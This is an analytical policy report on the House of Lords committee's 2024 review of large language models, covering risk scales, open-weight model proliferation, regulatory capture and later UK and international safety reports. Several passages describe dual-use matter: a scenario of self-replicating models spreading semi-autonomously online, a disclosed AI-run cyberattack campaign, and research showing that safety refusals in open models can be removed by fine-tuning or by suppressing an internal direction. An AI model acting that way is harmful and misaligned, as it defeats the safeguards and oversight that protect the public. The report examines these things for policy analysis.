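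Jain's $1,000 could pay for a campaign's material but hardly for the whole campaign. He also told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that 60–80% of the Russian money had gone on creating and testing messages, so even if AI made all of that work free, $2–4 million of a $10 million campaign would remain. The committee rightly wrote only of "materials". Neither the $1,000 nor the $10 million figure measures whether anyone believed the messages. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, was more concerned about cloned voices and generated images, because people tend to trust what they see and hear but do not automatically trust text. In the committee's reasonable worst case, interference by states or others undermines confidence in a national election, and people continue to disagree about whether the result was valid.

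The committee asked the government whether it was expanding its defences in these four areas. The government listed its programmes but declined to say. The committee recommended that the government work with industry to scale up these defences quickly and publish a register of AI risks, preferably aligned with the classified assessment behind the National Risk Register.

### Placing real harms in the table

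The committee did not say where any particular event would fall on its scale, but it gave figures for two, including WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack. WannaCry affected 30% of NHS trusts in England and cost the health service £92 million. That cost is "limited" on the scale's economic column, £8 million short of "moderate". "Catastrophic" begins at £10 billion, more than a hundred times the cost of WannaCry. The cost does not measure all of the harm. Hogarth described processes shutting down at more than 80 trusts and a huge amount of disruption to patients.

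Terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, or just over five a year on average. Terrorism's place in the table depends on the number of years counted.

| Period | Deaths at the 2003–2021 average | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 5 | Minor |
| Three years | About 16 | Limited |
| Eighteen years | 93 | Moderate |

If language models doubled the rate of deaths from terrorism, they would cause about 16 more deaths over the committee's three years, which counts as "limited". To be catastrophic within that time, they would have to cause more than ten times as many deaths as all terrorists did in eighteen years. Deaths from terrorism vary widely from year to year, however, and the London bombings of July 2005 alone killed 52 people. Because a risk register scores single events, such an attack would count as "moderate".

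Both examples fit the committee's range of minor to moderate. They also fit the register, which rated cyberattacks on infrastructure "moderate" in 2023, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*.

Abuse imagery is hard to place in the table because it does not usually kill anyone and causes no financial loss that economists could add up. The Cabinet Office counts effects on mental health as casualties, so under the casualties column any wave of images that harmed more than 2,000 people would be "catastrophic". Yet the committee placed the whole category at "moderate" or below. It gave no count of victims, so it is unclear how it arrived at that level.

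Part of the difficulty is that the register deals with emergencies, whereas abuse imagery is an ongoing crime. The Cabinet Office had removed serious and organised crime from the 2023 register for this reason, reclassifying it as a chronic risk. It estimated that such crime cost at least £37 billion a year. The committee's table would class that as catastrophic every year, even though the cost builds up gradually. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that AI could be both a chronic and an acute risk, but it used a scale designed for acute ones.

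An election that half the country refuses to accept is just as hard to place. It might cost nothing and hurt nobody, or it might lead to riots, and the table would count only the riots. The register's full method would handle both harms somewhat better, because officials would score public outrage and the burden on the police, but none of its seven dimensions is trust in democratic institutions. The "minor to moderate" label is therefore meaningful for cyberattack and terrorism but closer to a guess for abuse imagery and disinformation. It does not show that the committee measured those last two harms and found them small.

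### Catastrophic risks

The committee called events "catastrophic" if they caused more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties "and/or" over £10 billion of damage, but in its conclusion it wrote of thousands of UK deaths *and* tens of billions in damage. A cyberattack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic under the first wording but not the second, which makes the forecast harder to check.

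It described three threats, all of which would need a highly advanced model without sufficient safeguards. It wrote no reasonable worst cases for them.

The first risk was the release of a biological or chemical agent. The committee cited a June 2023 study by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues as evidence that language models could already give a would-be attacker relevant information. But the government had acknowledged in October that studies of this kind had not controlled for web search. The committee also noted that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. Its witnesses added little evidence. Russell reported that some American national security officials were worried about terrorists using language models in this way, but he offered no evidence of his own.

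The committee classed all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear releases as catastrophic, although the register distinguishes them by size. ITPro reports that the register rated large attacks "catastrophic" but small ones "limited", a level below cyberattacks on infrastructure. Small attacks would be easier to carry out, so modest help from a model would be most likely to lead to one of these. The committee's only possible mention of them is a few words on weapons instructions in its terrorism entry.

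Cyberattack appears on this list as well as the near-term one. The committee imagined next-generation models, perhaps after extensive fine-tuning, that could improve and copy themselves, move around the internet with little supervision and carry out sophisticated attacks. It accepted that no such system existed, but said developers were making progress on the components. It cited weak evidence for this leap in capability, including an internet forum post about a possible breakthrough at OpenAI.

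The last threat was an infrastructure accident. If companies connected language models to water, gas or electricity systems, a sudden failure might cut off supply, and engineers might struggle to find the fault in a system that nobody fully understands. John McDermid, who studies safety-critical systems at York, contrasted this with aviation, where engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. The committee noted that when UK air traffic control failed in 2014, engineers traced the bug within 45 minutes. An infrastructure accident could happen with an open or a closed model.

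The committee based its judgement that catastrophes were "not likely" within three years on the majority view in its oral and written evidence. Its footnote cites two oral answers and five written submissions, three of which came from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. These companies were selling the models, and the committee had itself warned that organisations might have an interest in downplaying risks. But some of them were also calling for tougher safety rules, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted people to think their products were harmless.

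McLean confirmed that an AI catastrophe, unlike a pandemic, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering routes that could lead to catastrophe and their warning signs. It said the institute should then plan defences and find ways to encourage developers to build safety in from the start. The three-year forecast had little support, because without agreed warning signs the committee could not tell how close a catastrophe was. It could only report that most of the people it asked did not expect one.

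### Uncontrollable proliferation

The committee then discussed open models under the heading "Uncontrollable proliferation". It observed that developers kept releasing more capable ones and that customising them was becoming quick and cheap. It wrote that some models took only six hours and a few hundred dollars to train, citing an article about Koala, a chatbot that Berkeley researchers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA. The dollar figure therefore excludes the cost of training LLaMA itself.

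Witnesses on both sides accepted that a release is permanent. Google DeepMind called the spread of an open model's capabilities irreversible, and Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes weights, conceded in evidence to UK Parliament that nobody can take back a released model. The committee concluded that there was no "undo" function if a serious flaw was found, and no central registry for tracing a model's origin. Developers might be able to mark their models in a way that survives copying, but research on this was at an early stage. The Royal Academy of Engineering added that many models would be hosted abroad, where British regulators could not easily reach them.

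The committee did not regard closed models as a complete answer. Hackers, spies and disgruntled employees have all taken information from well-protected organisations, and LLaMA's weights were leaked. The committee also accepted that openness can speed up security fixes as well as misuse.

The committee found a "credible security risk" from the spread of highly capable open models, but thought that a complete ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It did not argue either point at length. Its evidence makes it fairly clear why a ban would be ineffective, since a British ban would not remove existing copies or stop releases in other countries. Whether a ban would be disproportionate is harder to assess, because that depends on how one compares the risks with the benefits to competition that the committee described in Chapter 3. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, was also undecided.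 He told Parliament that he would favour open source if AI were to stay at its current level, but that the danger would become much more serious as models grew more powerful.

Instead of a ban, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended that the AI Safety Institute develop new ways to identify and track models after release, standardise the documentation that developers publish, and review how far it is safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. Tracking would help investigators trace the origin of a model they found in use. It would do little to reveal private copies on people's own computers, which the Internet Watch Foundation said offenders used. The review was the more important task because it would take place before release, when a developer can still keep the weights private. The committee also wanted someone to monitor the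 "cumulative impacts" of open models, which is the right approach if each release adds only a little to the one before.

The chapter links open models to both everyday and catastrophic harm, but the evidence for everyday harm is much more specific. The entries on terrorism and abuse imagery describe particular things people had done with models running outside any developer's control. For catastrophic harm, the committee gave only a general expectation, writing that it could not rule out a disaster as open models became "more widespread". It did not mention open models in its paragraphs on biological and chemical weapons or infrastructure, and its cyber paragraph had only a related reference to fine-tuning. Hogarth's example of what he called "irreversible proliferation" was also child abuse imagery, even though his taskforce was giving priority to cyberattacks and biological threats.

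The rest of the chapter covers two subjects that the committee did not rate on its scale. It judged existential risk, a threat to all human life, almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to do so within ten. In the same paragraph it called the risk a "remote chance". If the committee was using the yardstick's terms, these statements conflict, because "highly likely not" within a decade leaves a chance of 10–20%, while "remote" means no more than 5%. This is another reason not to interpret "not likely" too precisely. The chapter ends with bias and data protection, which it treats as existing problems for society.

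### Compulsory tests and take-down powers

The committee proposes enforcement measures in Chapter 7. At the time, the government relied on voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised in June 2023 to give the government early access to their models, and more companies made pledges at Bletchley. Camrose told Parliament that no Chinese company had signed a testing agreement with the UK, and that the signatories were mostly American, with Mistral of France as the exception.

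The committee thought it "naïve" to rely on such promises for long. It pointed to the turmoil in OpenAI's leadership in late 2023 as a sign that the people who make these agreements can suddenly be gone, and it expected capable models to come from countries less friendly to Britain. It was also unclear what the government could do if a company ignored its safety advice. Camrose suggested that the company might be breaking an existing rule, and that if it was not, this would be evidence that the government needed to regulate. Thousands of people could already have a copy of an open model by then.

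The committee therefore recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would have to share the results with the government, which would gain the power to make them follow safety recommendations and to suspend a release. If a model posed a credible threat to public safety, the government could also order the developer to recall it or order websites to take it down.

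Most of these powers would be weak against open models. A recall would affect only users who chose to obey it, and the 4chan users had already shown how a determined group can get around a take-down notice. Only the power to suspend a release could be used early enough to keep a dangerous open model out of circulation, and it would work only on developers within reach of British law.

Much would also depend on which models counted as "high-risk high-impact". The committee considered defining them by size, computing power, cost or capability. It found none of these a perfect guide and suggested a combination that could change with the technology. It thought capability was probably the best measure and the hardest to apply. The choice matters a great deal for abuse imagery because offenders use image generators far smaller than a frontier language model. A threshold based on size or cost would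 miss these generators, but one based on specific dangerous capabilities might not.

Brooks told the committee that he thought a government evaluation before release would suit new and dangerous abilities that emerge in the largest models. For deliberate misuse, such as unsafe images or disinformation, he recommended protections at several levels, including the model, the applications built on it and the platforms where people share the results. This was convenient for Stability AI because it spread responsibility beyond the company that publishes the weights, but it was also realistic, since no test before release can prevent every later alteration.

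The committee was worried about regulatory capture, so it insisted that the tests should not create undue barriers to the market, "particularly to open access providers". But it left the AI Safety Institute to work out how a test could be strict enough to stop a dangerous open release and still cheap enough for a small developer to pass.

### The three-year judgement at the end of 2026

The committee's main forecast covers the three years from publication, which end on 2 February 2027. It will have held if no language model causes a catastrophe before then. That would only weakly support the committee's judgement, because three years without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome whether the true chance of one was 1% or 40%.

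The committee's reservation now matters more than its forecast. It said it could not rule out a catastrophe "as next generation capabilities become clearer and open access models more widespread", and both have since happened. The best closed models are far more capable than they were in 2024, and the best open models are only months behind them on cyber tasks.

Part of the committee's catastrophic cyber scenario has also happened, though without catastrophic damage. The scenario involved agents that moved around the internet semi-autonomously and carried out sophisticated attacks. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI system did most of the work, but the attackers broke into only a few of their targets. The committee had treated such abilities as a sign of catastrophic risk, but the damage also depends on an attack's targets and their defences.

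The inquiry's reasoning about cyberattacks has become outdated faster than its reasoning about biological weapons. In 2024 it could say that the necessary cyber capabilities did not exist, but this is no longer a safe assumption. It named expertise, materials and facilities as the obstacles to a biological attack. A better model may supply some of the expertise, but an attacker still has to obtain the materials and facilities elsewhere.

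## The Lords' warning about regulatory capture and the government's replies

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the firms they govern instead of the public. The Government Office for Science had mentioned the possibility in Annex A, but the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk "real and growing" in Chapter 3 of its report. The committee worried that companies selling closed models might shape the safety rules for everyone, and that rules meant to prevent a catastrophe could also drive out cheaper open competitors. It did not conclude that the safety concerns were false. It asked for safeguards on how officials make policy and declined to back either open or closed models.

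### How capture might happen

Witnesses including Ian Hogarth, who led the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, stressed that the public sector had little expertise and needed closer links with industry. The committee feared that officials who could not judge technical claims themselves would come to rely on a narrow pool of company experts for both policy and technical standards.

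Those companies have an interest in the answers, because a rule that is expensive to follow keeps new competitors out. Critics also complained that warnings of catastrophe dominated the AI safety debate and often came from the people who had built the models. The critics thought this drew attention away from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable output.

Policy could therefore drift towards the companies' interests without anyone acting in bad faith. The committee called this "inadvertent" capture and named groupthink, where nobody systematically challenges a dominant view, as a related problem. Its footnote on groupthink cites Parliament's work on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry, which examined Britain's role in the Iraq war.

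The committee saw signs of growing private influence. It cited a press report that large technology companies were funding the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI, and noted that both camps were setting up industry bodies. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promotes open science. The committee did not identify any British rule that a company had influenced to its advantage.

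### The witnesses and their interests

The committee observed that commercial interests partly shaped the arguments it heard about openness.

| Witness | Interest | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Backs OpenAI, whose leading models are closed | Supports open technology in general, but powerful open models need more guardrails |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Develop closed models | As Microsoft |
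| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in technology start-ups | Large AI firms must not form a "government-protected cartel" |
| Stability AI | Publishes the weights of its image models | Government should make open innovation and competition an explicit aim |
| Hugging Face | Hosts open models | Openness brings transparency and lets a community improve the models |
| Mozilla.ai | Develops open AI tools | Openness lets more people experiment, which creates a "virtuous circle" |
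| Meta | Publishes the weights of its Llama models | Language models can be a "force for inclusion", for example for people with impaired sight |

The advocates of openness had as much at stake as the companies they criticised. Any rule that made it harder to publish weights would have hurt Stability AI and Hugging Face directly. Andreessen Horowitz had a financial reason to dismiss "speculative claims of AI risk", because the start-ups it invested in might have to pay for safety tests. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model that undercuts OpenAI costs it few sales.

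Microsoft and Google's commercial interest is a good reason to check their claim that published weights create security risks, but it does not make the claim false. The NTIA, an American government agency with no models to sell, has likewise concluded that people with direct access to the weights can remove safety features. On the other side, Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the committee that past inaction on competition had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, which also has no models to sell, had concluded that a healthy AI market would need both open and closed models at the frontier. The NTIA's and CMA's findings are compatible, because a model can be good for competition and also easy to misuse.

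Two of the strongest warnings about regulatory capture came from people who were not selling AI. One was Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, who saw "a very serious danger". His warning went against the interests of DeepMind, after which his chair is named. He recalled that open-source software had helped Google compete with Microsoft, and he thought large technology companies now favoured closed systems because they did not want newcomers to disrupt them. By the time of the inquiry, Google and Microsoft were both urging more guardrails on powerful open models, which suggests that a company's view of openness depends partly on whether it is the challenger or the incumbent.

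The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned that incumbents might turn their "economic heft into regulatory influence" and distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". The institute was well placed to comment on market power, but it had no special authority on whether the risks were improbable.

### Testing the argument

The shortage of expertise was real, and the government tried to remedy it. Donelan (2024), then the science secretary, reported in April 2024 that the AI Safety Institute had recruited 30 technical experts, some from leading AI companies. She said its technical team had 168 years of combined experience in frontier AI, or between five and six years each if the team consisted of those 30 people. Hiring from AI companies makes it harder for them to mislead the government, because the recruits can check companies' claims in ways that generalist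 officials cannot. It probably does less to prevent groupthink, since the recruits may share the companies' assumptions.

Whether closed-model companies gain from safety rules depends on the rule. Suppose a compulsory test costs £1 million. A company with £10 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the test, while a start-up with £2 million in revenue would spend half. This burden depends on a company's size and has little to do with openness. Meta could easily afford to test its open-weight models, but a small company with a closed model could not. A rule that required developers to monitor their users or withdraw a faulty model would be different, because no open-weight developer could comply, however much it spent. The committee did not separate these two kinds of rule, although they need different remedies. Exempting small firms would solve the cost problem, but it would not help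 a large open-weight developer with a duty it cannot meet.

Exemptions also carry risks. Getty Images, a picture agency that was then suing Stability AI over copyright, warned the committee about "gaps in the fabric of regulations" that might let open models avoid their obligations. A small developer can publish a dangerous model, particularly if it has fine-tuned someone else's.

Warnings of catastrophe come only partly from companies with closed models. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were among the sources for the committee's reassuring three-year forecast. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records Lord Vallance, the science minister in the next government, describing how experts disagreed about existential risk. He said that Yann LeCun of Meta had called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", that Demis Hassabis, who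 runs Google DeepMind, wanted a middle way, and that Geoffrey Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger. Another peer, Lord Strasburger, reminded the House that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely. Hinton was the most alarmed of the three and had the least to gain commercially, though this compares only three people.

The argument about capture is strongest where policy rests on forecasts, because that is where officials depend most on developers. Developers can see their unreleased models and outsiders cannot, so a company might overstate or understate what its next model will do, and an official without access would struggle to tell. Camrose's case for restricting open models rested on a forecast, since he would have favoured open models if they could be frozen in their current state.

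The committee's evidence that the government's priorities drifted is a timeline of 2023. In March and April, ministers announced a £100 million taskforce to build British capability in AI and encourage people to adopt it. In June, the Prime Minister announced a summit on AI safety. In July, the government disbanded the AI Council, which had advised it since 2019. The timeline shows that priorities changed, but not why. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the government might have become more concerned about safety even without lobbying. The committee established that capture could happen, and did not claim more than that.

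### The Taskforce chair's investments

The committee cited Hogarth's position as an example of how hard conflicts of interest are to handle. Before his appointment in June 2023, he and his investment platform had invested extensively in businesses connected with the policy area he would lead. The department announced that he had agreed to several measures, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) or safety tools for them. An investor in safety tools could profit if the government made safety a priority.

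The committee's members questioned Hogarth in public and the department's most senior civil servant in private. They were reassured that the government took the matter seriously, and they commended Hogarth for entering public service at a financial cost to himself. The committee stated that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. The dates fit that conclusion, since the Prime Minister announced the safety summit eleven days before the department announced Hogarth's appointment.

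The committee complained that the department had set no deadline for confirming in public that Hogarth had completed the agreed measures, and had published too little about what they were. It said this also made it harder for Hogarth to answer critics by pointing to a public record. It asked for more information about such arrangements in future, and for a public statement within six months of each senior appointment confirming that the agreed measures were complete.

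### What the committee asked for

The committee wanted the government to make market competition an explicit policy objective. It said this meant that regulation should not "stifle low-risk open access model providers", though the government did not have to favour either open or closed models. It also said the government should work with the CMA to keep competition in foundation models under close review.

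The UK also had a national interest in this. Of its roughly 3,170 AI companies, 1,889 were in the smallest size category and only 132 were large. Few were likely to build language models, but many might build products on other companies' models and would suffer if a few suppliers controlled the price.

Someone has to decide which open models are "low-risk", and that requires technical judgement that the committee thought officials lacked. If officials rely on companies with closed models for that judgement, a policy meant to protect competition could harm it.

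To guard against regulatory capture, the committee suggested that officials measure how new policies and standards affect competition, receive more technical training, and publish proposed standards for consultation. It also suggested red teaming, in which some people are assigned to find weaknesses in a proposal. When the committee asked Camrose what his department was doing about capture, he spoke of removing barriers for smaller companies but did not suggest that the department would strengthen its governance.

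### The letters of spring 2024

Donelan's formal response, dated 17 April, dealt with all seven of the chapter's conclusions and recommendations in three paragraphs. She agreed that open-source AI would help competition and innovation, and promised that any future measures against dangerous models would be "nuanced, targeted" and avoid or minimise harm to valuable open-source work. On competition, she cited a bill that would give the CMA stronger powers in digital markets.

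Her paragraph on integrity covered only personal conflicts of interest. Anyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare them, and the department would then manage them under an agreed process. She did not mention regulatory capture in those paragraphs, or say whether officials would use red teaming. Declaring interests such as shares in an AI company does not show whether all the advisers a department consults have come to think alike.

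Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, made much the same objection in her letter of 2 May, the day Parliament published the response. Stowell (2024) was "disappointed" that the government had not publicly committed to stronger safeguards against capture, and wrote that these had to "go beyond declaring interests". She repeated the request for an explicit competition objective, under which officials would consider competition whenever they designed or reviewed a policy, and people inside and outside government would criticise the result. She added that even an unfounded perception of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

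In her reply of 16 May, Donelan (2024) argued that the government already had this objective, because its Plan for Digital Regulation made promoting competition and innovation in digital markets a core aim. That plan dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and covers digital markets in general, whereas the committee wanted an aim for AI policy. She came closer to the request when she wrote that the government would need to consider, before legislating, whether new measures would unduly dampen competition.

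Donelan also said officials were consulting OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub about open-source development. OpenUK and Mozilla had clear reasons to defend openness. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which had told the committee that powerful open models needed more guardrails, so the larger companies had some influence even among the open-source advocates consulted.

On capture, she wrote that the government had brought technical experts in-house "without compromising our impartiality". She also stressed that the AI Safety Institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. This only partly answered the committee. It meant that anyone at the institute with ties to industry had less direct power, but the institute was also meant to supply the evidence on which ministers would base their rules, and the committee was concerned about that kind of influence. Six days later the Prime Minister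 called a general election, which his party lost.

### The debate of November 2024

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, four months after Labour took office. Stowell again asked for an explicit competition objective and warned against policies that would limit open-source development. She still wanted compulsory safety tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models, because a low threshold would catch too many small businesses. She also objected to the new science secretary's suggestion that governments should treat technology companies like nation states. She said ministers should deter bad behaviour by these companies, "not defer to it".

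Stowell welcomed the department's decision to publish the conflicts of interest of its key senior figures, which met at least part of the committee's request. Lord Kamall, another committee member, warned about rent seeking, in which large companies lobby for rules that benefit them at other firms' expense. He asked what the government currently thought about open and closed models and whom it was consulting.

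Vallance did not answer that question, and he said nothing about regulatory capture. He told the House that innovation needed fair and open competition, and that the CMA would soon be able to use its new powers. He also promised new binding requirements for "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, and said the government would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. Limiting the law to so few companies would have met Stowell's concern about small firms. It would also have weakened the theory that incumbents wanted safety rules to burden their rivals, because the rules would have applied mostly to the incumbents. But Vallance called the existing voluntary model of safety testing "the correct one", which made it unclear how much the law would change.

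By the end of the debate, the committee's requests stood as follows.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make competition an explicit aim of AI policy | Donelan pointed to an existing aim for digital markets; Vallance added no new one |
| Do not stifle low-risk open providers | Donelan accepted it in principle |
| Keep competition under review with the CMA | Both governments agreed to work with the CMA |
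| Protect policymaking from capture, for example by red teaming | Neither government made a commitment |
| Publish more about senior figures' conflicts | The department did this in part |

Neither government openly rejected anything in the chapter, but ministers did not respond to the proposed safeguards against regulatory capture, which were the committee's main remedy for its main concern.

Conflicts of interest became an issue again in 2026, when Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic. He had advised the Prime Minister on AI, and the Labour government had asked him to write its AI action plan. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).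 She described the Anthropic post as a lobbying role and called holding both positions "a clear conflict of interest", but did not allege that Clifford had acted improperly. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step back from particular decisions. The Lords had raised similar questions about transparency almost three years earlier.

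### No frontier AI law by December 2026

The law that Vallance promised has not appeared. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), an October briefing for MPs, said the government had introduced no legislation to bind the developers of the most powerful models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported the same month that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

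Ministers have looked for narrower powers instead. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related threats and to ensure serious incidents are reported. It then proposed a new clause for the bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

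The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, it listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The government had no statutory right of access to models and no power to halt their deployment, and there were too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee was also concerned that Chinese developers were producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt.

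On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he feared Britain might lose access to the most advanced models and that he opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if there were a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

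The Lords had feared safety rules that would protect closed-model companies from open competitors. The UK has no frontier law, so British open-weight developers have not faced such rules. But a lack of rules can also favour large companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Donelan had acknowledged in April 2024 that businesses could be "on the hook" for risks arising from how someone else had trained a model.

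Reynolds's argument also shows how companies can influence policy without lobbying. If ministers expect to lose early access to models by passing a law, they may drop it before any company objects. This is close to the dependence that worried the committee, although it leads to fewer rules instead of rules that favour the companies. This does not prove capture, because Britain has limited power over American companies, and an independent government might reasonably value early access to their models more than a law it could not enforce.

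The fear of losing access applies mainly to closed models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the AI Security Institute can download and test them without permission, and the developer cannot take them back in protest at a new law. But the institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. The Chinese companies that now lead in open-weight models had signed no testing agreement with the UK when Camrose gave evidence.

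## The International AI Safety Report's first editions, 2024 and 2025

The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, an account of what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. Thirty countries agreed to support it, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio and the other experts put off the question of open release in the interim edition but gave it its own section in the full edition, where their clearest example of added harm was sexual imagery rather than biological weapons.

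### Who writes it and how

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published both editions and the AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat, but a group of researchers, mostly from universities and research institutes, wrote the text, and Bengio took ultimate responsibility for it. Stuart Russell and John McDermid, who had both given evidence to the Lords, were among the senior advisers. Thirty countries and several international organisations nominated the members of an advisory panel. In all, 75 experts contributed to the interim edition and 96 to the full one.

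According to DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the full edition, neither industry nor governments influenced the content. That is a little too strong, because a panel nominated by governments helped to shape the scope of the interim edition, and companies reviewed the full one. The companies were at least a mixed group, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell access to closed models, as well as Meta, Hugging Face and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The acknowledgements in Annex A had named nobody from Meta.

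The experts summarised existing research and ran no tests of their own. The research did not have to be peer-reviewed, but it had to state its methods and limits and deal fairly with objections. The experts recommended no policies because, in their view, policymakers have to decide how to balance AI's opportunities against its risks, and how cautious to be where the evidence is unclear. The panel would probably have struggled to agree on recommendations anyway, since it included nominees from both the United States and China.

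Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They count image generators and some models trained on biological data as general-purpose AI. Their scope therefore includes abuse imagery, which the UK government's discussion paper of October 2023 left out.

### The interim edition of May 2024

DSIT's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024) briefly discusses open release in a passage on how developers deploy their models. It contrasts the closed GPT-4 with the open Llama 3. It notes that scientists were still discussing the advantages and disadvantages of open models for reducing risk, but says it will not discuss these in detail.

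In a later chapter, the experts described one advantage of publishing weights, which is that it gives outside researchers the access they need to look for certain weaknesses in a model, study its inner workings or fine-tune it. Companies were increasingly keeping their best models private. The experts mentioned a possible compromise, in which outside researchers get full access to a model in a secure environment while its weights stay unpublished.

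The experts were more definite about the kinds of misuse, which they distinguished largely by how strong the evidence was. They called fake content that harms individuals "relatively well-documented". One study had found a 135% rise in new kinds of deceptive email in a sample of accounts between January and February 2023, when many people were starting to use ChatGPT. The timing suggests a link, but a rise over so short a period does not show that ChatGPT caused it. The experts mentioned child sexual abuse material only briefly and gave no figures.

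The International AI Safety Report treated it as established that AI can cheaply produce convincing text and images for disinformation, but not that this has much effect. In one experiment, AI systems were as persuasive in a debate as human opponents. In another, three rounds of conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 15–20%, and the effect lasted for up to two months. This is good evidence that AI can change minds, although in the second experiment it was correcting false beliefs. A propagandist also has to reach an audience, and some researchers thought this was harder than producing the material.

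The evidence on cyberattacks was weaker. AI systems could complete basic security exercises and break into a very insecure website, but they seemed unable to carry out attacks that required planning over many steps. The experts found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber work.

The experts were most doubtful about the risk from biological weapons. The few existing studies did not clearly show that a model helped people more than the internet did, and none had tested whether models helped with practical laboratory work. The experts found "no strong evidence" that current systems posed this risk, though they could not rule it out for future ones. They did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons because too little research existed.

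### Seven levels of access

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* replaced the two categories of open and closed models with seven levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney |
| Programming interface | Connect their own software to the model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
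| Fine-tuning through an interface | Adapt the model without holding its weights | GPT-4o |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it themselves | Llama 3, Mixtral |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also see how the developer built it, under a licence that limits its use | BLOOM |
| Fully open | Use, study and change everything freely | GPT-NeoX |

The decisive step is from fine-tuning through an interface to open weights, because the developer can then no longer withdraw the model. Even the largest files are easy to share. The biggest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, fits on a USB stick and reportedly leaked before Meta released it. Licence restrictions such as BLOOM's may deter companies that fear being sued, but not criminals.

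The experts also cited research on how easily people can remove safeguards. In two studies, researchers had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models by fine-tuning them. Another study had found that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity, which anyone with the weights can suppress. Attackers can also use weaknesses they find in an open model to find weaknesses in closed ones. Publishing one model may therefore make others less safe, an effect that an assessor would miss by treating closed models as a fixed baseline.

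One benefit of open weights is that anyone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training one. The experts put the computing cost alone at $191 million for Google's Gemini and expected it to exceed $1 billion for the most expensive model by 2027. As a guide to the possible economic benefit, they cited an estimate that €1 billion of European investment in open-source software in 2018 had an economic impact of €65–95 billion.

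The experts were less confident than the Lords committee that openness helps competition. Open weights probably help the companies that build applications. But a developer whose open model becomes the industry standard can use other people's improvements for free and recruit engineers who already know its technology. The experts could not say whether open release would make the market for the models themselves more or less concentrated.

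The reports also told policymakers that some rules cannot work for open-weight models. For example, developers do not know how to build in a watermark that users cannot remove, and they have no technical way to restrict fine-tuning once the weights are public.

### The two examples of marginal risk

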